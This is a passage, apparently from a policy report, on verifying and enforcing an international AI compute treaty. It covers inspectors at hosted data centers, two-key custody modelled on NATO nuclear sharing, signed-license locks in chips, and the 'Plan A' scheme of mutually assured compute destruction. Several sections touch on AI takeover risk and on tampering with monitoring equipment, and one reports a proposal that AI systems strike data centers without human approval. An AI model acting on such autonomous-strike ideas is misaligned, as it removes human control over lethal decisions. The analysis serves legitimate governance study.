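| Consent needed | The owning state's | The host's and the owner's | The host's for visas, the agency's for the building |
| Speed of entry | 24 hours after approval under the MIRI draft | About 29 hours on INF terms | Immediate for staff, slower for outsiders |
| Permanent presence | Precedents at Votkinsk and Magna | No precedent in the INF hosts | Built in |
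| Inspectors' protection | Diplomatic, if the inspected state honors it | Diplomatic, and the host can enforce it against the owner | Mostly limited to official acts |
| Protection of equipment | Two-party store, or a sealed room on site | The same, but two governments may want to examine it | The agency's own property |

The hosted facility needs two consents, but it protects inspectors better than national custody would. If the owner's guards detained an inspector in Norway, Norwegian police could intervene. Under national custody, the inspector could turn only to the authority that ordered the arrest.

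### What a refusal would signal

Governments sometimes refuse inspections because they are cheating. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, after its samples did not match the country's declaration. North Korea refused, and in March it announced for the first time that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Other refusals are harder to interpret. In August 2022 Russia suspended American inspections of its nuclear forces under the New START treaty, complaining that sanctions and closed airspace kept its own inspectors from traveling. The United States replied that nothing was stopping them. Russia had just invaded Ukraine and had political reasons to be uncooperative, so the refusal was poor evidence that it had too many warheads. The dispute also shows that inspectors may need consent from the countries along their route. A landlocked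 host such as Switzerland could admit every inspector and still depend on its neighbors to let the aircraft through.

A state can also obstruct inspections without denying entry, by rejecting particular inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its agreement with the agency allowed. Other inspectors continued the visits.

A refusal to admit inspectors is stronger evidence of cheating when honest governments rarely refuse. Suppose one government in twenty is cheating, every cheat refuses inspectors, and one honest government in ten also refuses. About a third of refusals would then come from cheats. If the treaty allowed so few excuses that only one honest government in a hundred refused, about five in six would. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning explains why the narrow grounds for objection in the INF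 agreement mattered. It is also an argument against any clause that lets a government postpone visits for unspecified security reasons.

Under national custody, a government that refuses inspectors is the one under suspicion, but it also has the most plausible innocent reason, since its own secrets are in the building. At a hosted facility, such as one in Norway holding Japan's chips, either government might refuse. If Norway turned inspectors away while Japan was willing to admit them, the most likely explanation would be a dispute over something else, unless Norway had just seized the chips. If Japan locked the building while Norway wanted it open, other governments would have good reason to worry, though Norway would be on their side and controls the power supply. In an enclave, a refused visa would mostly reflect the host's relations with the applicant's country. It would be much more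 alarming if the enclave's director refused outside inspectors, because there might be no government secrets to explain the refusal.

The host and the owner might blame each other for a blocked inspection. Norway might say that the company would not unlock the door, while the company says that the police had closed the road. The INF treaty required the inspected country to acknowledge each notice within an hour. A compute treaty could require the host and the owner to send separate acknowledgments, each confirming that it had cleared its part of the journey. Other governments would then know within an hour or so whose consent was missing.

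## Two-key custody and NATO nuclear sharing

Inspectors would need the consent of two governments to see the Japanese company's chips in Norway. An agreement could also put those chips under two-key custody, in which running them requires the consent of two parties and either can stop them. The United States and its allies have decades of experience with such arrangements, because the United States wanted to keep nuclear weapons in allied countries without handing them over.

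### American bombs in allied vaults

The United States stations nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey under NATO's sharing arrangements (Hood, 2026, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*). *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016), a briefing for Congress, put the number of bombs in the five countries at around 200 in 2016. Outside estimates have since fallen by about half.

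American troops guard the bombs in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters. Each bomb reportedly has an electronic lock, called a permissive action link, that stops anyone from arming it without a code, and the codes stay in American hands. Some allies contribute fighter aircraft and train crews to deliver the bombs. In a war, the American president would have to release the weapons to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who is always an American (Alberque, 2017, *The NPT and the Origins of NATO’s Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*). Every member except France sits on the group that develops NATO's nuclear policy.

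NATO says the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of the nuclear bombs it bases in allied countries. Custody means that American soldiers hold the bombs, and control means that the president decides whether to use them. The host country has only a partial veto. Belgium, for example, could ground its pilots and close its airspace, but Washington could still use nuclear weapons based elsewhere.

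### Britain's key and America's key

Britain had a stronger veto over the sixty American Thor missiles that it agreed to host in February 1958. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how British crews ran the missiles while American officers had charge of the warheads. Each air force would have received orders through its own chain of command. At the launch site, a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

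The British government, under attack from the Labour opposition over American nuclear operations in Britain, asked for a clause that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". It got a real veto, because only one American took part in each launch and he could not have fired a missile against the wishes of the British crew around him. The American veto was less secure, because the missiles never had electronic locks and a British crew might have found a way to arm one. One British officer recalled that looking for ways around the two keys was "a game we all played", and in 1960 another accidentally armed a missile when he leaned on the American keyway.

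If the owner's key to a hosted data center were a password held by one engineer working among the host's staff, the owner would be as exposed as the Americans were.

The Americans also gave up some custody so that the missiles could launch faster. Under the first plan, the warheads would have stayed in a central store, and getting the missiles ready would have taken 57 hours. British intelligence expected at most a day's warning of a Soviet attack, so from 1960 the warheads stayed on the missiles, which could then launch in 15 minutes. American officials struggled to explain how they kept "exclusive custody" of a warhead attached to another country's missile. Compute facilities can avoid this tradeoff because a training run can wait two days for permission, so the second key can stay in another country.

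### Incirlik in July 2016

On July 15, 2016, part of the Turkish military attempted a coup, which tested how well such arrangements survive unrest in the host country. Woolf reports that about 50 of the American bombs were at Incirlik air base at the time. The base was an operational center of the attempt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up* (2016). A tanker aircraft from Incirlik refueled the jets that bombed the Turkish parliament, and the base's Turkish commander asked the Americans for asylum, as *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016) recounts. The Americans refused, and the Turkish authorities arrested him.

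According to the US Air Force, the power cut that followed lasted eight days. Nieves Camacho (2016), in *Day or night, 39th SFS shield Incirlik*, describes guards manning every post around the clock while off-duty troops lay in groups of 40 or 50 in the few buildings with generators.

The bombs stayed where they were, but nobody is known to have tried to take them, so the episode is poor evidence that the locks and vaults would have held. Woolf notes that these safeguards are meant to delay an intruder until troops can retake the site. Some analysts thought a determined group with inside help might eventually disable the locks, though most experts considered this extremely unlikely. Turkey also had no aircraft equipped to drop the bombs, which made them less useful to steal.

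Incirlik shows that a friendly host's chain of command can break in one night, and that the officers who share the site with the owner may be on either side of the break. The eight-day loss of outside power did not harm the bombs, but it would have stopped most data centers.

The United States could have moved the bombs, but another ally would have had to agree to take them, and Turkey might have seen the move as a reason to doubt the American commitment to defend it. Hood still listed Turkey as a host in 2026. An owner that wanted to remove its chips from a host country after a coup would face similar pressure to leave them there.

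### Whether sharing fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments have argued for decades about whether NATO's arrangements are lawful, and they disagree about the meaning of words that an AI treaty would also need. Article I of the NPT forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone "directly, or indirectly". Article II forbids all other parties to receive either.

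Critics say that placing a bomb in Belgium transfers it, and that Belgium's part in nuclear planning gives it some control. NATO governments answer that a transfer happens only when the weapon and control over it both change hands, which does not occur in peacetime. In wartime a Belgian pilot might take off with an American bomb, but Washington holds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would no longer apply by then.

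The best evidence for NATO's reading of the treaty comes from the negotiations. In April 1967 American diplomats gave Soviet diplomats written answers to four questions from the allies. One answer was that stationing weapons on allied soil involved no transfer until a decision to go to war, "at which time the treaty would no longer be controlling". The Soviets accepted the paper without comment and did not raise NATO again in the talks. Alberque, who ran NATO's arms control section when he wrote his study, concludes that Moscow tolerated sharing in return for keeping West Germany from controlling nuclear weapons in peacetime. But Washington published the answers only on July 9, 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature.

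Hood, an international lawyer, argues that handing bombs to allied pilots in wartime would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because nothing in its text suspends it during war. She finds the text too ambiguous to settle whether stationing, training and joint planning also break it. Dictionary meanings of "control" include a "restraining or directing influence", which could cover a mere veto, and having power over something, which might not. She advises opponents of sharing to rely on the disarmament duty in Article VI instead.

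The political record is awkward for both sides. Russia first argued in the treaty's meetings in 2014 that NATO nuclear sharing was incompatible with the NPT, then announced in 2023 that it was putting its own weapons in Belarus and cited American practice to justify it. *2026 NPT Review Conference*, from the Indian defense institute IDSA, reports that Russia objected again in 2026 to sharing in Europe. A Chinese report also calls the arrangements incompatible with the NPT, but Pacific Forum (2025), a research institute in Hawaii, considers its arguments long debunked. NATO (2026) told the review conference in April that the arrangements predate the treaty. The conference ended on May 22 without an agreed document, mainly because of other disputes, including one between Iran and the United States (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

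A treaty that capped the compute each state may control would run into the same ambiguity. Its text should state whether Norway's ability to switch off the Japanese cluster counts toward Norway's cap, because a private understanding between Washington and Beijing would leave every other member free to dispute the answer for decades.

### What could serve as a key

A data center needs electricity, network links and staff. If its chips have locks, it also needs licenses, short coded messages that let a chip keep working. Any of these could serve as a key if the party without it cannot find a substitute.

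| Possible key | Who would hold it in the Norwegian example | How the other party could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Norway | A power station on site, with its own fuel |
| Network links | Norway for the cables, the operator for the accounts | Satellite links, or working from inside the building |
| Staff | The French operator | Other trained engineers and new software |
| Chip licenses | The owner, the chip's maker, a government or an inspectorate | Defeating the lock on each chip, or stealing the signing key |

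Norway's control of the electricity resembles Britain's key to the Thor missiles, since Japan has almost no way around it. The keys Japan holds as owner are much weaker today, because if Norway seized the facility, Japan's veto would last only until Norway's technicians had installed new software.

| Owner | Host | Bomb with a code lock | Chips without locks | Chips that need the owner's license |
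|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consents | Consents | The ally can deliver it | They run | They run |
| Consents | Refuses | It stays in its vault | They stop when the host cuts the power | They stop when the host cuts the power |
| Refuses | Consents | It stays locked | They run for the host | They stop when their licenses run out |
| Refuses | Refuses | It stays in its vault | They stop | They stop |

The arrangements differ in the third row, where the host wants to use what it holds and the owner does not agree. Someone who steals a bomb and cannot defeat its lock has the nuclear material but no working weapon, while someone who seizes unlocked chips has a cluster that works as well for them as it did for the owner. Without locks, a hosted data center is under two-key control only until someone seizes it.

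### Locks inside the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed public design for a lock. Thousands of small circuits across the chip would each control an essential operation. Each circuit's allowance of work is zero when the chip powers up. The circuit generates a random number, which the operator passes to the license issuer. The issuer signs the number with a secret key and returns it. The circuit checks the signature, adds a fixed amount to its allowance, and blocks its operation when the allowance runs out. Old licenses cannot be reused because the number is new each time. Ten thousand of these circuits would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

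The rule that the allowance starts at zero would help an owner facing expulsion. If the French engineers had ten minutes before the police removed them, they could trip the breakers, leaving Norway with 100,000 chips that needed a Japanese signature to restart.

If the engineers were too slow, Norway would have whatever allowance remained. A week's allowance would let the cluster do about thirty times the training that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits for one model. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a broken cable does not halt legitimate work.

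Such locks were still proposals in 2026. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* called the time needed to design, make and distribute new hardware a central unresolved constraint. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026) was still urging governments to require location tracking in the next generation of chips, and the American chip-security bill also covers location. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* report no significant progress toward secure mechanisms, which is why the book's treaty relies on gathering chips in known buildings. They add that less secure but workable versions might take only months to develop.

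Even a weak lock might be worth having if a host seized the chips. If Norway needed a year to break it, the chips would have lost a fifth of their five-year life, and the owner would have had a year to retaliate. But Petrie designed the lock mainly against a secret private project with about a billion dollars. He considers it harder to stop a state that is openly trying to unlock chips it holds, which is what an owner would face after a seizure.

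Existing chips are a further problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects much of the world's compute to remain unlocked during a long transition. If owners replaced a fifth of their chips each year, 60 percent would still be unlocked two years after the first locked ones went on sale. A worldwide limit on training would have to work despite those unlocked chips. Hosting could avoid the problem, because an owner could keep its old chips at home and send only locked ones abroad. However, if rivals wanted to hold each other's chips as hostages, locks would reduce what the holder gained by seizing them.

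### Who signs the licenses

The simplest way to get two-key custody is for the host to control the electricity and the owner to hold the signing key. Neither could then run the cluster alone for long. But an outside inspectorate would have no key, so the two governments could break the treaty together. If the inspectorate also had to sign, it could refuse as soon as either government locked it out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names a treaty body or a national regulator as possible issuers of such signatures.

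The number of signatures needed matters as much as who signs. Suppose Japan owns a cluster in Norway, and Japan, Norway and an inspectorate each hold a key. If the chips need all three signatures to run, any key holder can halt the cluster. If any two will do, no single key holder can halt it by withholding a signature, but Norway could seize the chips and run them with the inspectorate's signature. An owner worried about seizure should insist that its own signature is always necessary.

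That gives the owner a means of blackmail. A host that cuts the power loses the income from selling it, but an owner that refuses to sign licenses loses almost nothing. If Norwegian hospitals had come to depend on the cluster, Japan could demand a fishing concession and refuse to renew the licenses until it got one. The agreement could list the only grounds for refusal and give a copy of the signing key to a neutral court, which would use it if the owner refused on any other grounds. The court would then also need protection from theft and pressure.

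If chip makers ran the system, the United States would be the obvious issuer, since American companies design most AI chips. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, calls this an enormous transfer of power to one country and compares it with the European worry that Washington could switch off the F-35 fighters it has sold to allies. The F-35 has no such switch, but it depends on American maintenance, software and intelligence. A chip that needed American permission to keep running would justify the worry, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones.

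Rivals would also suspect the lock itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each bloc could build its own security processor for every device. The device would shut down unless the two processors gave matching results, so each would catch a hidden flaw in the other. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude. Aarne and Petrie estimate that using two processors might raise the cost of the security from, say, 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent. Inspectors could also take apart one device in every thousand. They would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 doctored devices but almost no chance of detecting a single one, which may be enough to steal a model.

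### When a refusal stops harmless work

Refusing to license a data center may shut down a bank that depends on it, whereas refusing to launch a missile disrupts no one's everyday work. For this reason, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) opposes a complete off-switch and proposes slowing the chips by degrees instead.

In a license dispute, the Norwegian cluster's chips could be cut to 1 percent of their speed. The hospitals could keep their most important services, while a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than six years instead of a little over three weeks. The throttle would be much less useful against small runs, because the cluster would still reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in 23 days. A veto on dangerous work alone would be better, but the issuer would have to know what the chips were computing, and nobody has yet solved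 that part of verification.

### Keys lost in a war

Two-key systems depend on communications that may fail in a crisis. Orders to launch Britain's Thor missiles were supposed to come from the Air Ministry in London and the American strategic command. Sir Kenneth Cross, who commanded the Thors and Britain's bombers during the Cuban missile crisis, recalled that he could reach neither headquarters, although one of his staff officers remembered continuous contact.

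A cluster with Petrie's locks would need working communications every few days, even in peacetime. If a missile brought down the Norwegian grid, the chips would restart with no allowance, perhaps while the cables to Tokyo were also cut. Petrie proposes renewing the allowance with messages sent by satellite or carried by hand on storage devices. Delivery might take days, so hospitals would need a few unlocked servers of their own.

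Losing the signing key would be worse than losing the line. If an enemy destroyed every copy, $3 billion of chips would never run again. Keeping copies in several countries makes that less likely but gives thieves more places to steal one. Petrie recommends separate keys for separate batches of chips, so that one theft does not unlock them all.

If an invader occupied Norway, it would control the building and its electricity supply, but the signing key would still be in Tokyo. Japan could shut the invader out of the cluster by letting the licenses lapse, though that would also cut off any Norwegian hospital that still relied on the cluster.

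## Placing compute within a rival's reach

NATO's two-key arrangements developed between allies who each wanted a say over the same weapon. Rivals could use the same kind of dependence as a threat. If a government keeps its chips where a rival can seize or destroy them, it has something to lose by breaking an agreement, and the rival can punish it without bombing its homeland.

Rivals could exchange chips, with each hosting the other's in its own territory. They could each build facilities in a third country that the other can easily reach. Or they could leave the chips where they are and threaten to sabotage any project that goes too far. An exchange gives each rival possession of the other's working chips, while the other two options mainly let it break them.

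### Spreading nuclear plants in 1946

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, written in March 1946 for a committee led by US Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could do only safer atomic work, under license.

The panel did not believe that the Authority could defend its plants against their host countries, and thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. It relied instead on spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a "strategic balance", so that if a government seized those on its soil, other nations would still have similar ones on theirs. The panel also acknowledged that while all the plants were American, other countries had to trust American intentions or build their own in secret.

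Chips could be spread across countries in the same way. Suppose an agency divided 100 units of compute equally among five countries. A host that seized its share would hold 20 units, and each of the others could seize 20 in response. If one country hosted 75 units, all the others together could seize only 25.

This kind of balance stops one country from getting ahead, but it does not prevent a race, because countries would naturally respond to a seizure by seizing facilities themselves. A government that seized a reactor in 1946 would still have had to extract the plutonium and build a bomb, which would have given other governments time to decide how to respond. A government that seized a cluster of unlocked chips could finish a large training run in weeks, leaving the others less time.

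The plan was never tried. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the United Nations, with penalties that no veto could block. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted in December, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. An agreement to spread compute could fail the same way, since the leading side wants proof of compliance before it gives up its lead and the other side wants that lead gone first.

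### When rivals hold each other's chips

The 1946 plants would have belonged to an international body. Rivals could instead exchange their own chips as hostages, as kings once exchanged sons.

Suppose Brazil and India are rivals. Each owns 100,000 H100-equivalents of compute, as much as the imaginary Norwegian cluster, and puts half of it in the other's country.

| What happens | Units Brazil can use | Units India can use |
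|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 100 | 100 |
| Both seize, and the seized chips work | 100 | 100 |
| Both seize, and the seized chips are useless | 50 | 50 |
| Both destroy the chips they host | 50 | 50 |
| Brazil seizes, and India does nothing | 150 | 50 |
| Brazil disables its own chips in India, then seizes India's | 100 | 50 |

If both governments seize the chips they host and the chips still work, each loses 50 units and gains 50, so neither loses compute overall. The owners may lose models they failed to erase, and installing new software takes time, but these are small penalties for breaking a treaty. The threat of mutual seizure deters violations only if the seized chips are useless to the host or the host would destroy them.

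The country that seizes chips first can do better. If Brazil seizes India's chips and India hesitates, Brazil has 150 units for as long as its machines in India keep running. On the assumptions used for the Norwegian cluster, Brazil could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 15 days, while India would need 46. The safer move for Brazil is to shut down its own chips in India remotely before seizing India's, which leaves India with no working Brazilian chips to seize in return. This works only if Brazil's chips have locks and India's don't, so an exchange would need equally good locks on both countries' chips.

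Destroying hosted chips is a weak response to cheating unless the cheating country has put nearly all its chips abroad. Suppose India has 100 units, 50 of them in Brazil, and secretly starts the same run on all 100, which would take 23 days. If Brazil finds out on day 10 and destroys the units it hosts, India finishes on day 36. If Brazil finds out on day 20, India finishes on day 26. If Brazil hosted 90 units and destroyed them on day 10, India would need until about day 141.

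Real rivals are also unequal. On the shares by location given earlier, the United States would start with 75 units and China with 15.

| What each side places with the other | After both seize, if the chips work | After both destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Half of its own chips | US 45, China 45 | US 37.5, China 7.5 |
| 7.5 units | US 75, China 15 | US 67.5, China 7.5 |

Suppose the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 15. If each places half of its chips with the other and both seize the chips they host, China's compute triples and the United States loses 30 units. China would have a reason to provoke a breakdown of the agreement, and the United States would have a reason not to sign it. If each places 7.5 units, mutual seizure changes neither side's total, but mutual destruction raises the American lead from five to one to nine to one. Only rivals with equal holdings can place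 chips with each other so that neither mutual seizure nor mutual destruction shifts the balance.

### Sabotage without an agreement

A state can threaten a rival's data centers without hosting them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which resembles nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage, which could be a covert cyberattack on a training run or, at the extreme, a missile strike on the data center. The three think the leading powers are already in this position because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

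MAIM needs no treaty, host or inspectors. It bears on siting only in that Hendrycks and colleagues advise building large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos.

The threat depends on knowing what a rival's chips are doing, which outsiders cannot reliably tell without access to the site. Carrying it out may also mean attacking a nuclear power on its own territory. Chips in a third country could still be attacked, and the host country would be exposed to the danger, as the Gulf states were when Iran hit Amazon's data centers there in 2026.

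### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would keep the deterrent and make it less likely to start a war. *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out the plan, was published online on July 9, 2026, according to the Japanese company Timewell (2026). It is a recommendation written as a year-by-year story, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

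Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the Plan A scenario, describes its first steps in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through customer records, which the authors think would find 98.5 percent of them. All the chips then go to licensed data centers that both sides may audit. Sites used for research and training publish their activity, while sites that only serve customers stay private.

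The threat of destruction is meant to solve a problem created by the growth of computing capacity during the slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director and a former OpenAI researcher, gives an example in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Two countries that were a year from superintelligence when they signed in 2029 might be only a month from it in 2033, because they would have so many more chips. If the deal then collapsed, perhaps over Taiwan, the race would be far faster than the one it had prevented. The plan therefore calls for data centers built after the deal to be easy to destroy, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction.

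One proposal combines two methods. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from China, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. Because someone might find a way around the codes, the United States would also build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could send forces to seize the other's data centers.

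Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy their own chips before the enemy arrives. This matters because, in the seizure model, capturing working chips rewards the captor. The expectation is optimistic, because engineers can erase a model in minutes but would need longer to smash the servers, of which a cluster the size of the Norwegian one has about 12,500. The codes would have to keep the captor from using the remaining chips, which would work only if chipmakers had built the necessary locks by then.

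Placing compute within a rival's reach is meant to make destroying it expensive enough that nobody does so lightly, but less likely to lead to a world war than firing missiles at Northern Virginia. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he regards this component as a fail-safe and that Plan A could work without it, at greater risk.

The authors do not expect governments to adopt Plan A. According to 80,000 Hours, they put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 percent. Friedman gives their range as 3 to 15 percent. The ranges may come from different versions, since the authors were still revising the scenario in late September. Friedman also reports that they estimate a chance of about 48 percent that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that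 risk were the same each year, the chance of either happening in the first four years would be about 23 percent.

### How fast a collapse would go

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that the plan would make its own failure more dangerous. He compares it to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. By his reading of the scenario, the world has about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as when the slowdown starts, and 10,000 times as much by 2040.

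The danger depends on how much extra chips would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Davidson, citing the project's own estimate, says ten times the compute makes it about five times faster. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his team guessed about three times faster for the same increase, which he rounded to ten times faster for 100 times the compute. The table assumes that the explosion would take a year without the extra chips.

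| If the deal collapses in | Compute compared with the start | Duration on Davidson's figure | Duration on Kokotajlo's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 4 days |

The gap between the two estimates hardly matters by 2040. Even at their fastest, Soviet missile inspectors needed about 29 hours to reach an American base, so Kokotajlo's four days would leave two governments little time to decide anything after an inspection.

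Destroying the new chips would return the world only roughly to the first row, because algorithms published under Plan A would still be known. The plan requires companies to publish new algorithms, and the governments then ban the ones they consider too dangerous. Davidson points out that a government that abandoned the deal could start using all the banned methods at once.

The force of this objection depends on what would have happened without the deal. Someone who thinks that an intelligence explosion is coming soon and would almost certainly kill everyone would see little added harm in speeding it up. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, Plan A creates the danger. Davidson is sympathetic to the plan anyway, because the extra compute could also make AI safer. Developers could use larger models whose reasoning people can read, instead of the smaller, more opaque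 models they might otherwise need to reach the same ability.

### Noticing in time

The deterrent works only if the rival notices a breach before it is over. Davidson worries that a government could tamper with the monitoring equipment, start a secret intelligence explosion, and keep copying the results elsewhere until the rival destroyed its data centers.

Kokotajlo proposes that research sites publish their logs in real time, so that companies, academics and foreign governments would all be reading them. He contrasts this with monthly audits, which leave everyone free to misbehave between visits. Auditors from both countries would also work at each new site, perhaps alongside others from Singapore and Switzerland. More observers would make a false explanation harder to sustain, but they would all be reading logs from the suspect's own machines.

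Many breaches would also be hard to classify. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where the AI Futures Project discussed the scenario with readers, imagines an Indian company that publishes a new training method but leaves out the details. Academics complain that its model seems smarter than it should be. By the time the American regulator gets an answer from the Indian one, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. Destroying thousands of data centers would not be a suitable response to such a breach.

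*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A details how to make compute visible and destroyable but has no procedures for making decisions. An agreement could fill part of this gap by letting each side withhold codes from one site at a time. A government accused of hiding a training method might then lose a tenth of its new capacity for a month, a penalty someone might actually impose.

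### Deciding to destroy

Davidson is most concerned that a government would detect a breach and do nothing. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because Russia would attack in return. Under Plan A, the same reasoning would stop China from destroying American data centers even if the United States cheated, since China would lose its own.

In Forethought's scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040, China has 20 percent and everyone else has 45 percent. Each country also keeps a reserve beyond the rival's reach. These reserves match the holdings from before the deal, with 80 percent belonging to the United States and 8 percent to China. If everything else were destroyed, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

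A Chinese leader who caught the Americans cheating would therefore have to weaken China further to punish them. If Washington retaliated against China, the American share would rise from 35 percent to 80 percent, though of a far smaller total. A president who cared more about the American lead than about the economy might look for a pretext to retaliate. Beijing could reduce this temptation by insisting on equal reserves, but the United States would resist because it would lose that advantage.

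The destruction would also go well beyond chips. A government that lost its data centers but kept its chip factories could soon replace them, and robots could build new factories. Plan A would therefore put both the factories and the robots within the rival's reach too, in special economic zones. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy, and doubts that any government would do it. The threat is believable only while both governments remain convinced that a fast explosion could end in AI systems taking over, and a new president might not be convinced.

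In the LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that each country can gain power by building more capable AI than is good for the world, and so would always have a reason to cheat. Another replied that countries sometimes keep commitments even when breaking them would benefit them. Both points hold for past arms treaties, but few of those treaties required a government to wreck its own economy to enforce them.

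Davidson suggests that as the stock of chips grows, highly reliable AI systems should bomb the data centers if they detect a breach, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it conflicts with the Shenzhen understanding about human involvement in major military operations.

Friedman's objection about false alarms is also strongest against an automatic system, because no person would judge whether an alarm was real before the system acted on it. If monitors watched 1,000 sites and wrongly reported a breach once in every million days of watching a site, they would raise three or four false alarms in a decade. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was mistaken.

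Friedman adds that vulnerable assets can make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side has submarines and other weapons that would survive a first strike, so neither has to act quickly. Data centers in Mongolia would be vulnerable to such a strike, and a government that expected to lose them within days would be tempted to use them for a forbidden run before that happened. The protected reserves help only a little, because in 2040 they would be a tiny fraction of what was at stake.

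Either side could instead try to defend its sites. Davidson suggests that a cheating country might land troops around its data centers and disrupt the rival's forces, so he would ban the United States from having any military presence in or near the country that hosts its chips, and apply the same rule to others.

A third strong power would complicate this arrangement further. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers would have to be within American reach and others within Chinese reach, so neither country could stop Europe by itself. If Europe and China cheated together, the United States could not destroy all of their compute.

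In comments reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, notes that any one of two to five governments could cause a "global compute winter". He prefers this to letting a few actors cut off whomever they dislike while exempting themselves. A government that used this power would suffer from it too, which is a better safeguard against abuse than anything in American export law.

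### Canada and Mongolia

The choice of host countries has attracted the most ridicule. Kyle Corbitt, quoted by Mowshowitz, cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers in 2030, especially if the reason is that Canada is "a soft target for the US". Friedman says the scenario treats both countries as convenient locations, when each would bargain for its own interests.

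Kokotajlo says that it doesn't matter which countries host and that others would volunteer. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and might want one. In return for hosting, it could get money, a view of what the data centers were doing, or ownership of some of them. Mowshowitz doesn't think finding hosts is an especially hard part of the plan if the money is good, and he points out that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until they were signed. His reply is fair on price, but it doesn't address what the hosts would be agreeing to.

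Canada would be allowing the United States to send forces onto Canadian soil to capture Chinese property, which Kokotajlo describes with the word "annex". The Canadian government would dislike that word, because President Trump spent much of 2025 saying that Canada should become an American state.

A rival can also use this kind of permission for more than its intended purpose. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved the right to act alone to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey cited that right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and its troops are still there. A hosting treaty would have to specify which buildings the rival could enter, who would decide whether a breach had occurred, and how soon the rival had to leave.

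The two sites also differ in how easily their owners could supply them. Canada has long coasts, so China could supply its data centers there without crossing American territory. Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so every replacement chip for an American site there would have to cross the territory or airspace of one of them. China could slow the site down in peacetime by delaying shipments.

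China has put pressure on Mongolia before. After the Dalai Lama visited in November 2016, China imposed new charges on goods crossing the border and called off loan talks, and within weeks Mongolia's foreign minister said the government would not let him return. American data centers in Mongolia would rely on a host country that depends on China. Washington would have similar leverage over Canada, which sells most of its exports to the United States, but Canada has more ways to avoid the pressure.

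Electricity may limit the plan before politics does. One 1-gigawatt site, the size of Stargate UAE, would use about as much electricity in a year as Mongolia's power stations now generate. The paper predicts that AI and robots will make construction very fast by then.

Third-country sites would give inspectors the same advantages over national custody as other hosted sites, and the rival's forces would be close enough to back the inspectors up. Companies would like the arrangement much less than inspectors would. One commenter on LessWrong doubted that investors would welcome data centers in Mongolia under threat of Chinese bombing. He guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market drop 30 to 50 percent as large as the drop from dismantling the chip industry altogether.

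### Doing without the extra chips

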